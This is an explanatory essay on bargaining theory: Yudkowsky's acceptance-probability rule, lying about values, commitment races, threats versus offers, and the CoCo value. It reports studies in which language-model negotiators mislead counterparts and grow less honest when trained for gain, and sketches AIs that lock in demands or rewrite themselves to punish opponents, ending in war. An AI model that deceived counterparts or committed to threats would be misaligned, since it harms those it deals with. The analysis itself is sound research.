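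Some language models are soft responders. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models for the smallest share they would accept in an Ultimatum Game. The answers averaged 0.2 per cent for GPT-5 mini, between 10 and 17 per cent for three other models, and 36 and 47 per cent for the remaining two. If these averages were fixed cut-offs, a proposer that met the six models equally often could demand 83 per cent every time and receive about 55 per cent on average, even though two models would always refuse. The models were mostly small, and their answers varied with the sum at stake and with whether the prompt described the players as humans or AIs, so the figures are a poor guide to how common soft responders are.

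### Opponents that come back with a better offer

Return to the division of $10, and suppose the responder applies the rule separately to every offer it receives. The opponent first offers $1 and, if the responder refuses, offers $5. The responder accepts the first offer five times in nine, so the opponent expects

(5/9) × 9 + (4/9) × 5 = $7.22,

and the responder expects only $2.78. An opponent that works its way up through offers of $1, $2, $3, $4 and $5 does better still and expects $8.33. If it raises its offer by a cent at a time, it gets nearly everything, because the responder accepts each of the early offers about half the time.

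The responder could decide that after one refusal it will accept nothing worse than an even split. This stops the opponent from raising its offer gradually, but the opponent can still offer $1 first and then $5. It gets its fair share of $5 even if the first offer is refused, so the break-even probability of accepting that offer is zero. A responder willing to accept a fair offer later must therefore refuse every unfair offer now. Two agents who honestly disagree about fairness would then be back in the deadlock that the lottery was meant to prevent. If delay reduces the second deal's value to the opponent from $5 to $4.50, though, the responder can accept the $1 offer up to 11 per cent of the time without making it profitable.

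A better solution is to apply the lottery to one final offer. The responder can refuse the opening offer, explain its policy and announce that it will consider only one more. Or it can make counteroffers that favour itself, keep bargaining until the opponent stops improving its terms, and then draw lots on the last offer. In both cases, if the lottery rejects the final offer, the responder has to stop bargaining, even if the opponent immediately offers an even split.

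This means giving up some deals that both sides have good reason to make. A seller may turn to another buyer after a refusal, find that the sale goes worse than expected, and return with a better offer. Either side may also learn more about what the goods are worth.

Suppose honest opponents offer $4 and, after a refusal, learn something that would lead them to offer $5 if talks reopened. Reopening talks raises the responder's expected payoff with these opponents from $3.33 to $4.17. Strategic opponents offer $5 if the responder never reopens talks, but start with $1 if it does. Reopening therefore lowers the responder's expected payoff with them from $5 to $2.78. It raises the average payoff across all opponents only if honest opponents outnumber strategic ones by more than eight to three. Publishing a policy of reopening talks would also encourage designers to write more strategic opponents.

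Transparent agents may be able to do better, because a responder can check whether the opponent's program would have raised its offer after any refusal. The responder could agree to reopen talks only after an outside event, such as a failed sale, that both sides can verify and the opponent did not control. It is unclear what general test would identify which events should count.

### Opponents with somewhere else to go

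An opponent that can take the same demand to someone else loses less from each refusal. Suppose it can make only one $10 deal but can approach several responders, all of whom follow the rule and assume that it gets nothing if they refuse. If it demands $9 from each in turn until one accepts, its expected payoff is $7.22 with two responders and $8.21 with three.

The same problem affects responders that shrink the deal instead of drawing lots, as in Yudkowsky's paperclip example. Suppose the buyer wants 100 paperclips and gains one cent on each at the fair price, or 1.5 cents at the low price. If one shop sells only 50 at the low price, the buyer gains 75 cents instead of a dollar, so it is better off paying the fair price. But if two shops do this, the buyer gains $1.50. To keep that gain below a dollar, the two shops together can sell at most 66 paperclips at the low price, or 33 each. With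 ten shops, the limit is six each.

Responders who know about one another could instead honour each other's refusals, so that an opponent that loses one lottery cannot enter another. They would have to share records and recognise an opponent that returned under a different name. A responder acting alone has to estimate what the opponent can get elsewhere and count that as the opponent's payoff after a refusal.

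A responder's outside options can protect it from exploitation. In *Bargaining and Reputation in Search Markets*, Atakan and Ekmekci (2014) model a market in which firms and workers meet and bargain, and can return to searching. Some participants always demand a fixed share, and even a negligible number of them can affect how everyone else bargains. But their working paper, *Bargaining and Reputation*, recounts Compte and Jehiel's result that if both sides would rather take their outside options than yield to an inflexible opponent, nobody gains by pretending to be inflexible.

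### Hidden or misstated payoffs

The rule penalises demands above the opponent's fair share, so it does not help against a lie that raises the fair share itself. Suppose an opponent has no alternative but claims that another buyer would give it $3. A responder that splits the gains from a deal equally will consider $6.50 fair ($3 plus half of the remaining $7) and always accept a demand for that amount. The responder can avoid this by counting only alternatives that the opponent can prove, but it will then underestimate the fair share of an honest opponent that lacks proof.

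*Lying in negotiations* shows that the problem is general. Suppose two players have agreed on a bargaining rule, and one knows the other's true preferences but can lie about its own. The liar can get any outcome that the rule would pick for the honest player and some other possible partner, by claiming to have that partner's preferences. The used car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, so Nash's rule sets the price at $6,500 if both are honest. A buyer who claims to value the car at only $5,200 gets it for $5,100 and gains $2,900 instead of $1,500. The seller has no reason to refuse, because the offer looks exactly fair under the rule.

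Yudkowsky first suggested the acceptance-probability rule in response to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining rule can always reach the Pareto frontier while giving nobody a reason to lie about their utilities. But the argument in *Lying in negotiations* does not assume that the outcome is on the frontier, so settling for less than the frontier, as Yudkowsky's rule does, does not by itself protect against lies about values. Armstrong (2013) argues in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* that fixing the disagreement point from outside does not solve the problem either.

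Players have no incentive to lie if one of them is picked at random to choose the outcome. In the running example, this means tossing a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10), so each player gets 5 on average, while Nash's rule would give them 6 and 8. *Lying in negotiations* suggests that only variants of this method are safe from lying, and that they lose much of what the players could gain by trading.

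The other remedies in *Lying in negotiations* make lying harder. An agent can investigate what its opponent really values by examining its code, history and reactions, and refuse to deal with opponents that make this difficult. It can also hide its own values, so that a liar does not know which false claim to make, or deal with many partners at once, so that the same lie has to work on all of them. Transparent agents can more easily investigate each other, but they find it harder to hide their own values. A program's code may still not show how much the person it bargains for values a car they want to buy.

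An opponent can also profit by exaggerating how badly conflict would hurt it. In the earlier game of Chicken, the other driver swerves 99.7 per cent of the time instead of 97 if it believes that a crash would give the insistent driver −1,000 instead of −100. The insistent driver's expected payoff is then about 4.69, more than twice its fair payoff of 2. To prevent this, the other driver has to assume the smallest plausible loss, which leads to needless crashes if the insistent driver was telling the truth.

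Transparent agents could solve part of this problem by making disclosure conditional. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries disputing a territory. Country 1 proposes a division without knowing whether country 2's army is weak or strong. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little, and a strong country 2 goes to war. Country 2 could let inspectors verify its strength, but they would also discover its weak point, which country 1 could then attack. So country 2 keeps them out and the war happens, even though country 1 would have offered enough to prevent it if it had known country 2 was strong.

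With conditional disclosure, each country's program first checks the other's. If both programs commit to the same plan, they reveal their private information and carry it out. If one program does not match, the other reveals nothing to it and punishes it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain any efficient outcome that gives each side at least what it could get while being punished. The proof assumes that nobody can falsify a disclosure, that the players start with the same beliefs about what might be true, and that their programs already aim at the same outcome. Because of that last assumption, the method cannot settle an honest disagreement about fairness, though it can expose a false claim about costs.

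Experiments with language models suggest that misleading claims are common but not always profitable. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers who placed a high value on the goods behaved like low-value buyers in about 14 per cent of their turns, apparently to avoid paying more. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), models bargained over groceries when only one side knew both sides' limits. The informed side usually misled the other about its own limit, yet the uninformed side got the larger share with all five models tested. The uninformed side tended to open more aggressively and concede less.

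That failure to profit may not last. When the researchers trained a small model to maximise its gains, it became a stronger but less honest bargainer. When they trained the buyer and the seller together, the result favoured the seller and reduced the total gains. A false claim can also prevent a deal. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes a negotiation with a false claim about costs in which both sides got nothing because the seller rejected a final price that would have given it 3.6 of the 4.2 units available.

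### Demands that the responder cannot see clearly

The responder also needs to know what the opponent is demanding. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) models a dispute in which one side claims part of a surplus and the other sees only a noisy signal of the claim before deciding whether to accept or fight. For example, a regulator may have to decide whether to close a factory without knowing exactly how much it pollutes. The claimant can take more than the whole surplus, in which case accepting would leave the responder worse off than fighting.

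Wolitzky proves that in every equilibrium in which the responder ever accepts, the claimant takes exactly the whole surplus. The responder gains nothing from accepting but must still fight some of the time, because otherwise the claimant would take even more. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation equal to the surplus, the claimant and responder agree only 38 per cent of the time. Letting the claimant describe its claim does not help, because it would always call it modest.

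Wolitzky's responder decides only after seeing the signal, but a transparent responder can do better by committing to a cut-off in its code. Suppose two agents divide $10, the noise in the signal has a standard deviation of $1, and the responder accepts if the signal is below $6.26. The claimant then does best by claiming $5, which the responder accepts about 90 per cent of the time, so each expects $4.48. If the standard deviation is $5, the cut-off has to fall to about $3.49 to keep $5 the claimant's best claim, and each expects only $1.91. The responder can still deter unfair claims, but with such a noisy signal it also rejects about 62 per cent of fair ones.

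If the same two sides meet repeatedly and both can see the signal, patient players can sustain almost any division by letting a bad signal sometimes trigger permanent conflict. Wolitzky shows that this fails when only the responder can see the signal, if the players base their strategies only on public information and the current signal. A responder that was getting a positive share would accept after any signal, so the claimant would raise its claim. Wolitzky therefore suggests that those who want to deter aggression should publish what they observe, including firms and governments that would rather conceal attacks by hackers.

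### The opponent's gain and the responder's loss

A responder can guarantee that its opponent doesn't gain by asking for more than its fair share if the opponent makes a single, final demand and the responder knows the relevant payoffs and keeps its random draw unpredictable. The guarantee covers only the opponent's payoff in that game. It doesn't limit the responder's own losses, which can be much larger than the penalty it imposes on the opponent.

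With Yudkowsky's exponent of 1.01, an opponent that demands $9 instead of $5 loses about three cents in expectation, while the responder's expected payoff falls from $5 to $0.55. The demand is therefore worthwhile for the opponent if it brings more than three cents of benefit outside the game, such as by weakening a competitor or building a reputation that helps the opponent get concessions from doves. The responder can increase the opponent's loss by refusing more often. An exponent of 2 raises that loss to $2.22 but lowers the responder's expected payoff to $0.31, so the responder still loses about twice as much as the opponent.

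## What if the other side commits to its demand first?

The acceptance-probability rule works by influencing what the proposer chooses to demand. But the proposer may have committed to a demand before reading the responder's code. Refusing then can't change the demand, and it leaves both sides worse off.

### The case for ignoring who committed first

Yudkowsky argues that the responder should accept a demand with the same probability however the demand came about. A proposer that can no longer accept less than $6 of the $10 still expects slightly less than $5, so it gains nothing by committing early. Yudkowsky concludes that commitment races occur only between agents that "act like idiots" when they meet an opponent that seems committed. The 2024 extension of the rule to games in general applies the same reasoning to Chicken. A driver who sees that the other has thrown out the steering wheel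 still swerves 97 per cent of the time, which leaves the other driver worse off than tossing a coin would have.

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit examined a cruder policy: ignoring all threats. He imagined two people who share an island and can read each other's intentions. One, who always carries out threats, has a bomb that would destroy the island and uses it to enslave the other. The slave escapes by becoming someone who ignores all threats, because the bomber gains nothing by threatening such a person. But one day the bomber forgets about the change and threatens to set off the bomb unless the former slave hands over a coconut. The former slave ignores the threat, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational to become a person who ignores threats but irrational to ignore this one. The acceptance-probability rule makes such an accident much less likely. The former slave would almost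 always give in, because a tiny chance of an explosion is enough to make the coconut not worth demanding.

### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents whose behavior does depend on who committed first. They judge every option only by its expected consequences from now on. Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone likely to give in and give in to any threat that is already credible. When such agents play Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. Each therefore hurries to commit before it has learned or thought as much as would be good for both of them.

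In an example from DiGiovanni's research agenda, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a disputed resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before discovering that their demands add up to 120 per cent.

This can happen even if neither agent is greedy. In an example from Kokotajlo, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies heavily. One defines bullying as demanding more than Nash's solution gives, and the other as demanding more than Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives. Many years later they meet and are locked into all-out war. In the running example, they would be fighting over two-thirds of a unit of player 1's payoff.

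An agent is first in a commitment race if the other's decision depends on its own and not the other way round, regardless of which agent decides earlier in time. It can lose that position just by thinking. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, points out that an agent that reasons about its opponent's likely move has already learned something about the opponent's strategy. If the opponent predicts that the agent will act on what it learns, the opponent can exploit this. An agent with only vague ideas about the game might therefore commit at once to being aggressive, for fear of what it would learn by thinking further.

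A transparent program can also fix its demand without reading the other side's code. A reader of *The Commitment Races problem* compared this to playing Chicken in a blindfold. Throwing out the steering wheel doesn't influence a driver who can't see it, so if both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to do it. But each then has to guess what the other will do, and if both guess that the other will swerve, they crash.

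### The symmetry objection

DiGiovanni (2023) argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that the acceptance-probability rule prevents conflict only if nearly everyone adopts it or demanders adapt to it. A responder that follows the rule refuses to adapt to the demander's commitment because adapting invites exploitation, and the demander can refuse to adapt to the responder's policy for the same reason.

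The example of the two AIs shows what is at stake. Suppose that both consider an even split fair and that conflict leaves each with 20 per cent of the value. Each AI can choose one of three policies:

- It can give way, which means asking for 50 but settling for 40 if the other has locked in 60.
- It can follow the rule, which means asking for 50 and accepting 40 with a probability just under (50 − 20)/(60 − 20), or three-quarters.
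- It can lock in a demand for 60 before it sees what the other has done.

The table shows what the first AI can expect.

| First AI's policy | Second AI gives way | Second AI follows the rule | Second AI locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Follows the rule | 50 | 50 | just under 35 |
| Locks in 60 | 60 | just under 50 | 20 |

If the second AI's policy is already fixed, the first never does better by following the rule than by giving way, and it does worse if the second has locked in a demand for 60. The rule helps the first AI only if it deters some AIs from locking in a high demand.

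Locking in 60 is a similar gamble. Compared with following the rule, it gains 10 against an AI that gives way and loses about 15 against another that locks in. An AI therefore expects to do better by locking in if it believes that AIs that give way are more than one and a half times as common as AIs that lock in. AIs that follow the rule hardly affect this calculation, because they leave the demander with almost 50, about what it would get by following the rule itself. If both AIs hold that belief, both lock in 60 and each ends up with 20.

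A reader of Soto's essay worked through the same problem with HawkBot, a program that always drives straight in Chicken. A driver that yields to HawkBot gives its opponents a reason to become HawkBots. If it doesn't yield, it is behaving like HawkBot itself, and two HawkBots crash. Two drivers that have both resolved never to give in to threats also crash, because each regards the other's refusal to swerve as a threat and its own as resistance.

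Soto adds that a demander could punish anyone whose notion of fairness is too far from its own. A demander that believes it deserves $9 can reject even splits most of the time, just as a responder that considers $5 fair rejects some low offers. Each is trying to make the other adapt, and the rule gives neither a mathematical advantage.

Yudkowsky denies that intelligent agents would play this way. If an opponent tried to get $9 by being one step more sophisticated, he would refuse anything less than $9 for himself, so that the attempt would fail. One participant in the discussion of *The Commitment Races problem* replied that such a refusal also hurts the agent that makes it, and that never rewarding such attempts is itself a notion of fairness, which other agents may not share.

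Yudkowsky's confidence comes partly from his view of the Prisoner's Dilemma. He never believed that two rational agents who knew each other well would have to defect, and he developed a decision theory in which they don't. DiGiovanni thinks comparing bargaining to the Prisoner's Dilemma is misleading, because bargainers, unlike the dilemma's players, disagree about which outcome to aim for.

Greater intelligence may not help either. As a Go program improves, it beats humans more easily, but not a copy of itself. Soto suggests that bargaining is like playing against the copy, because smarter agents get better at coordinating but also at getting a little more than their share.

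### Why conditions may not help

Each AI could try to avoid conflict by making its commitment conditional, demanding 60 per cent unless the other has locked in an incompatible demand. But if the other AI can read this condition, its best response is to lock in 60 per cent unconditionally. If both AIs do this, they end up in conflict, so choosing whether to include the condition is another game of Chicken.

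DiGiovanni accepts that adding conditions to a commitment can prevent simple mistakes. For example, an AI that commits to one impartial rule only because it has never considered another could promise to reconsider if it learns of one. It would still have a reason to keep its demand independent of the other side's. Choosing the right exceptions also takes time. In the discussion of his essay, Kokotajlo noted that an agent might realise while choosing them that a certain opponent will threaten it whatever it does. A cowardly agent would then make an exception for that opponent.

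Another hope is that an agent can avoid the race by being updateless, which means following the policy that looked best before it learned certain information. Suppose someone who can predict an agent's behaviour tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the agent gets $1,000, but only if it would have paid $100 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. An updateless agent therefore pays on heads without having committed to it earlier, even though paying no longer gains it anything. In the same way, it could work out during a negotiation what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, and act on that.

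Yudkowsky objected to Soto's description of updateless agents as afraid of information, since they can learn something without having to act on it. Soto agreed but replied that the agent must still decide whether its action will depend on what it learns about its opponent. If its action does depend on this, the agent can avoid a crash, but the opponent can exploit it. Otherwise, the agent relies on its initial guess. The agent can't look first and then decide whether to use the information, because that decision would itself depend on what it saw. The best choice depends on the agent's initial beliefs, and two updateless agents with different beliefs may choose incompatible policies.

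A mandatory delay before commitments become binding would have helped the two AIs that locked in 60 per cent. Each could have seen the other's demand and withdrawn its own. But both would have to accept the delay, and each could then try to make the other withdraw.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) at first proposed that an agent (here, an artificial superintelligence, or ASI) not simulate its opponent until after making its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining claim is that the method could keep a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster. Renegotiation programs have a similar purpose.

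### What could break the symmetry

Fair demands have the advantage of being compatible with each other. If two AIs each demand 50 per cent, both get it, but they can't both get 60 if they lock in that demand. DiGiovanni accepts this and expects very aggressive demands to be unusual, because fewer agents will accept them. He also thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. But an AI with unusual values might think an aggressive demand is worth the risk if it doesn't mind conflict much or is confident that its opponent will back down.

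Cooperation among potential targets would also help. A target that refuses a threat suffers all the harm from refusing, but the refusal also benefits everyone the threatener might have approached next. Targets that support one another can share that harm and punish the threatener together. In the discussion of *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo compared this to kidnapping. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. Others might also unite against an agent known for making threats before it can threaten them.

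Some asymmetries favour the side making the demand. Kokotajlo observes that an AI may be harder to retaliate against than a human bully. It can also carry out more devastating threats, and it can make them credible just by changing its code.

Natural selection could favour either agents that commit early or agents that adapt to their opponents. Soto compares an early commitment to a gambler's risky bet. Gamblers who stake a limited fraction of their wealth tend to outlast those who maximise their expected winnings, and agents that adapt might outlast reckless ones for the same reason. But agents that always adapt may lose most of their resources to those that exploit them. An AI could also commit early in its development, while it still holds odd beliefs about other agents that experience would correct.

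These arguments are all informal, and no formal decision theory yet yields the recommended behaviour. In the discussion of *The Commitment Races problem*, a researcher who had worked on the subject on and off since 2009 did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about one game into a general theory. Yudkowsky agreed that he could not resolve a basic structural problem, and said he had been describing properties a solution would need and had not derived one.

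Soto explains why existing theories don't solve this problem. Functional decision theory, which is closely related to logical decision theory, requires beliefs about how an agent's reasoning affects what others do. If those beliefs favour committing early, an agent that follows the theory will race to commit first like any other agent. Soto and Abram Demski developed a framework for agents that learn logical facts over time, but it doesn't specify which facts an agent should act on. Another researcher's unpublished results indicate good long-run payoffs, provided that there isn't too much information that is harmful to learn. Even if an adequate theory existed, two agents that shared it could reach different conclusions because they modelled the same negotiation differently.

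### Stones, boulders and messengers

A stone is a player whose behaviour is completely fixed, in a game with known payoffs. The 2024 extension recommends treating a stone like any other opponent, even if it has "Threat" written on it. In the Ultimatum Game, a stone marked "$9" demands $9 whatever the responder's policy is. It gets $9 from an agent that takes the best option available in each situation, but on average slightly less than $5 from an agent that follows the acceptance-probability rule. Refusing cannot change the stone's demand, but an agent that treats stones this way gives others less reason to use them against it.

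A critic asked what a driver should do about a real boulder rolling towards the car. The driver should swerve, and should do the same for a charging animal that cannot predict what drivers do. But if drivers swerve for anything that can't reason about them, other agents have an incentive to appear unable to reason about them.

The rule's defenders answer that the right response depends on how the boulder got there. If it started rolling by itself, swerving will not cause more boulders, so the driver should swerve. If an agent turned itself into a boulder because it expected drivers to swerve, the driver should treat it as a threat, even if the agent was thinking of drivers in general and made no prediction about this one.

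An agent can also send someone else to make the demand. For example, a company may employ customer service staff who keep their jobs by turning customers away and never referring complaints to a manager. These employees really cannot improve the offer. But the company benefits when the customer gives up, so the customer should respond to the company's incentives and its reasons for sending someone without authority.

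The responder therefore needs to know more than the other side's code. A messenger, a stubborn bargainer and a boulder may all behave in the same fixed way, so the responder must also consider whether someone made them that way, and why. A driver that treats a natural boulder as a threat and sometimes refuses to swerve risks a crash without deterring anyone, while one that treats a planted boulder as natural encourages others to plant more.

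Under the extension, an agent should also refuse any threat from an opponent whose payoffs it knows nothing about. As the critic pointed out, a driver who knows nothing about where a boulder came from doesn't know the payoffs behind it either, and would crash into it by following this advice literally.

### Threats and ordinary self-interest

A borrower who ignored all threats would also ignore a lender's warning that it will repossess the house if the mortgage goes unpaid. The lender would rather have the house than an unpaid loan, so it will repossess even if it knows the borrower ignores threats. Defenders of the rule agree that the borrower should pay. They don't count the warning as a threat, which in their sense is a conditional plan to harm the other side that the threatener would not otherwise want to carry out. For the same reason, a tenant should pay rent to a landlord who would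 evict them to make room for someone who pays.

Parfit made a similar distinction. He called a statement of the form "I shall do X unless you do Y" a warning if doing X would be worse only for the listener, and a threat if it would be worse for both. Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, explains that a threatener has to find a way to make the victim believe the threat, because carrying it out would normally harm the threatener or be irrational.

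Reputation makes it harder to distinguish a threat from ordinary self-interest. A lender may repossess a house even when doing so costs more than it recovers, so that other borrowers keep paying. A government may likewise punish a crime to deter other people from committing it. Both are acting in their own interest, but only because other people respond to the prospect of punishment.

One proposed baseline for telling threats from offers to trade is what the other side would do if it thought its target could not respond to incentives. Suppose someone demands $1,000 from a bystander to rescue a child. The demand is blackmail if the rescuer would have saved the child with no prospect of payment, but an offer to trade if the rescuer cares only about making paperclips and would otherwise have walked on. By this standard, a lender that warns it will repossess a house is making a threat if it would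 lose money by doing so, but not if it would profit.

This baseline is weak because an agent can change what it wants. If it comes to enjoy harming others, it would harm them anyway, so its threats look like offers to refrain. Defenders of the rule therefore don't count preferences that an agent adopted to influence its targets. To apply this exception, the responder again has to know the agent's history.

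Under another test, an offer is extortion if the target could rationally wish to have visibly committed in advance to rejecting it, and the other side knows this. The test gives a sensible answer for the mortgage, because nobody would have lent money to a borrower who had committed not to repay it. But ordinary haggling also counts as extortion under this test. In the used-car example, the buyer could wish to have committed to paying no more than $5,001, so a seller who proposed the even split of $6,500 would be committing extortion.

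Bargainers also have an incentive to misrepresent the baseline. *Extortion and trade negotiations* gives the example of a negotiator who says the president back home is crazy and asks for a concession. The negotiator makes no open threat and only asks for help preventing what would supposedly happen otherwise.

Even without deception, the baseline can be unclear. In another example from the same essay, two people are negotiating to trade water and food, and both will die if they don't reach a deal. The baseline could be no trade, but neither would ever choose that outcome. It could instead be a trade just large enough to keep both alive.

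A responder could try to avoid these questions by refusing only demands that exceed the other side's fair share, whether or not a threat backs them. A lender that asks for the agreed repayment would pass this test. But most notions of fairness start from what each side would get without a deal, so the responder still has to decide whether the other side's ability to harm it should increase that side's fair share.

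## What is a fair split when one side can threaten the other?

A notion of fairness that divides the gains from agreement rewards anyone who can make disagreement worse for the other side. Suppose two people would divide $10 evenly. If one of them can, at no cost, make the other $4 poorer whenever talks fail, agreement leaves the pair $14 better off than disagreement, instead of $10. Dividing that gain evenly gives the person making the threat $7 and the victim $3, because the victim's $7 share is counted from a loss of $4. The acceptance-probability rule cannot correct this, because a responder that regards $3 as its fair share always accepts $3.

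Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, quote Harsanyi and Selten's 1972 distinction between fixed and variable threats. With fixed threats, the situation determines what happens if talks fail. With variable threats, each side can choose among several ways of retaliating and commit to one in advance. Nash's 1950 solution assumes fixed threats, but in 1953 he let the players choose their threats, and the CoCo value builds on that later work.

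### Splitting a game into cooperation and competition

The cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value applies to two players who can make side payments, which also fix the exchange rate between their utilities. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), the Kalais' shorter paper, gives an example with two hot-dog vendors. Each vendor chooses between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and vendor 2 makes $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally.

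| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | (120, 40) | (240, 200) |
| Vendor 1 at the beach | (600, 80) | (300, 100) |

Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement both go there and make $400 between them. They could make $680 if vendor 2 went to the airport, but vendor 2 will want compensation.

To work out how much, the Kalais split the game in two. Player 1's payoff is *u*₁ and player 2's is *u*₂. Any payoff *u*₁ equals

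(*u*₁ + *u*₂)/2 + (*u*₁ − *u*₂)/2,

and the same holds for *u*₂ with the players exchanged. The first term is the same for both players, so on that part of the game their interests coincide and they should simply maximise it. The second term is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Let *M* be the largest total the players can reach together. Let *V* be the value of the contest in which player 1 tries to make *u*₁ − *u*₂ as large as possible and player 2 tries to make it as small as possible. Then

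CoCo value for player 1 = ½*M* + ½*V*,

CoCo value for player 2 = ½*M* − ½*V*.

For the vendors, *M* is $680. In the contest over the difference, both go to the beach, where vendor 1 makes $200 more than vendor 2. Vendor 1 should therefore get 340 + 100 = $440 and vendor 2 340 − 100 = $240. To reach this split, vendor 2 goes to the airport, and vendor 1 goes to the beach, makes $600, and pays vendor 2 $160 of it.

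The same numbers come out of bargaining with variable threats. Suppose each player names what it will do if talks fail, these fallbacks would give payoffs *t*₁ and *t*₂, and the players then divide the remaining gain evenly. Player 1 ends up with

*t*₁ + (*M* − *t*₁ − *t*₂)/2 = ½*M* + ½(*t*₁ − *t*₂).

Only the difference between the two sides' fallback payoffs affects the result, so a player does as well by naming a fallback that costs the other side a dollar as by naming one that earns the player a dollar. Kalai and Kalai point out that the solutions of Nash, Selten and several others agree with the CoCo value when side payments are possible, though they differ otherwise.

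### The axioms behind the CoCo value

Kalai and Kalai show that no other rule meets the following five conditions:

- **Pareto optimality.** The players' payoffs add up to the largest possible total.
- **Shift invariance.** If a player starts with an extra $100, it ends with an extra $100 and nothing else changes.
- **Payoff dominance.** A player that gets more than the other in every outcome of the game also gets more in the settlement.
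- **Invariance to redundant strategies.** Adding a move that only duplicates a lottery over existing moves changes nothing.
- **Monotonicity in actions.** A player never gets less because it has more moves to choose from.

The longer paper covers players with private information and adds a sixth axiom, that a player never gets more by knowing less.

The proof for games without private information starts by shifting the payoffs so that the CoCo value is (0, 0), which makes the largest total zero. Player 1 then has a strategy that guarantees it at least as much as player 2 gets. Give player 2 a new move that pays both players nothing whatever player 1 does. The largest total is still zero, and player 2 can't lose from having an extra move, so player 1 can't gain from the change. Now remove all of player 1's moves except the guaranteeing strategy. By monotonicity, this can't help player 1 either.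 In the remaining game, player 1 always does at least as well as player 2, and the new move keeps the largest total at zero. By payoff dominance (applied after a tiny shift to deal with ties), player 1 should get at least zero in this game, and therefore in the original one. The same argument applies to player 2. Since the total is zero, both get exactly zero.

Economists still build on this approach. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, give axioms for a value for games with any number of players, which matches the Kalais' solution when there are two. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) applies the decomposition to bargaining problems, where it singles out Nash's solution.

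### How to earn $500 from a button nobody presses

Suppose player 1 has a button that costs it nothing to press but costs player 2 $1,000, and the two have no other dealings. Their highest combined payoff is zero, which they get if player 1 doesn't press the button. If each player instead tried to maximize its own payoff minus the other's, player 1 would press the button and come out $1,000 ahead. The CoCo value gives player 1 $500 and player 2 −$500, so player 2 pays player 1 $500 not to press the button.

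In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor objects that bargainers who all use this rule would have a reason to invent ever nastier ways to hurt one another, because having such weapons would change the settlements even if nobody used them.

The incentive remains even if everyone can foresee the result. Suppose the button costs $300 to build. If only player 1 builds one, player 1 ends up $200 ahead and player 2 ends up $500 behind. If both build one, the threats cancel out and each has wasted $300. Each player does better by building whatever the other does, since building changes their outcome from $0 to $200 if the other doesn't build and from −$500 to −$300 if the other does. The rule for dividing gains has therefore created a Prisoner's Dilemma.

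Diffractor traces the problem to monotonicity in actions. In Chicken, a driver whose car never had a steering wheel cannot swerve, so any sensible opponent will. If the car is given a steering wheel, the opponent can reasonably ask the driver to swerve half the time, so the driver does worse despite having more moves. A rule that satisfies the monotonicity axiom must treat the driver who can swerve at least as well as the one who can't.

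This is also the step in the Kalais' proof that allows threats to affect the split. The proof first considers a player whose only available strategy is its most damaging one, then restores its other moves and requires that it receive at least as much as before. It is often sensible to pay to avert a harm that nobody is choosing to cause, but it doesn't follow that one should pay the same amount to someone who could just as easily do nothing.

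Kalai and Kalai defend the axiom from an arbitrator's point of view. An arbitrator wants both sides to reveal all their options, because that makes it easier to find the highest total payoff, and players will hide options that count against them. This is a good reason to reward an option like a better location for a hot-dog stand. But the axiom also protects a button that can only destroy value, even though revealing it never helps raise the total.

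### Falling back on an equilibrium

Diffractor's first repair keeps the even division of gains but restricts the fallback. If talks fail, each player must be doing what it would want to do given what the other is doing. A Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but Diffractor prefers a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal recommends a move to each player and neither gains by ignoring its recommendation. Two drivers who toss a coin to decide who swerves are in a correlated equilibrium. Agents that can coordinate on a deal can presumably also coordinate on a fallback, and correlated equilibria are much easier to compute than Nash equilibria.

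This changes nothing for the hot-dog vendors, because both would go to the beach anyway. But it removes the reward for a threat that costs something to carry out. If pressing the $1,000 button costs player 1 a cent, player 1 won't press it once talks have failed, so the fallback is (0, 0) and player 2 pays nothing.

But if pressing the button costs nothing, pressing it and leaving it alone are both equilibria. The settlement can then be anything from (0, 0) to (500, −500), depending on which one the players treat as the fallback. Chicken has the same problem. With the earlier payoffs, the fallback could be that the first driver always swerves, that the second always does, or that they toss a coin. The total is 4 in each case, so there is no gain left to divide, and the fallback alone determines each driver's payoff, which could be anything from −1 to 5. Diffractor recognises that the repair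 fails to choose among the equilibria and calls the result "fairly dissatisfying".

A commenter questioned the idea that extreme threats are not credible. An updateless agent could adopt a policy of driving straight in Chicken whenever bargaining fails. If that policy makes the other driver agree to good terms, it is the best policy available, and the agent would carry it out. On this view, such agents would carry out the damaging fallbacks behind the CoCo value, and calling these fallbacks bluffs assumes that an agent will reconsider once talks have failed.

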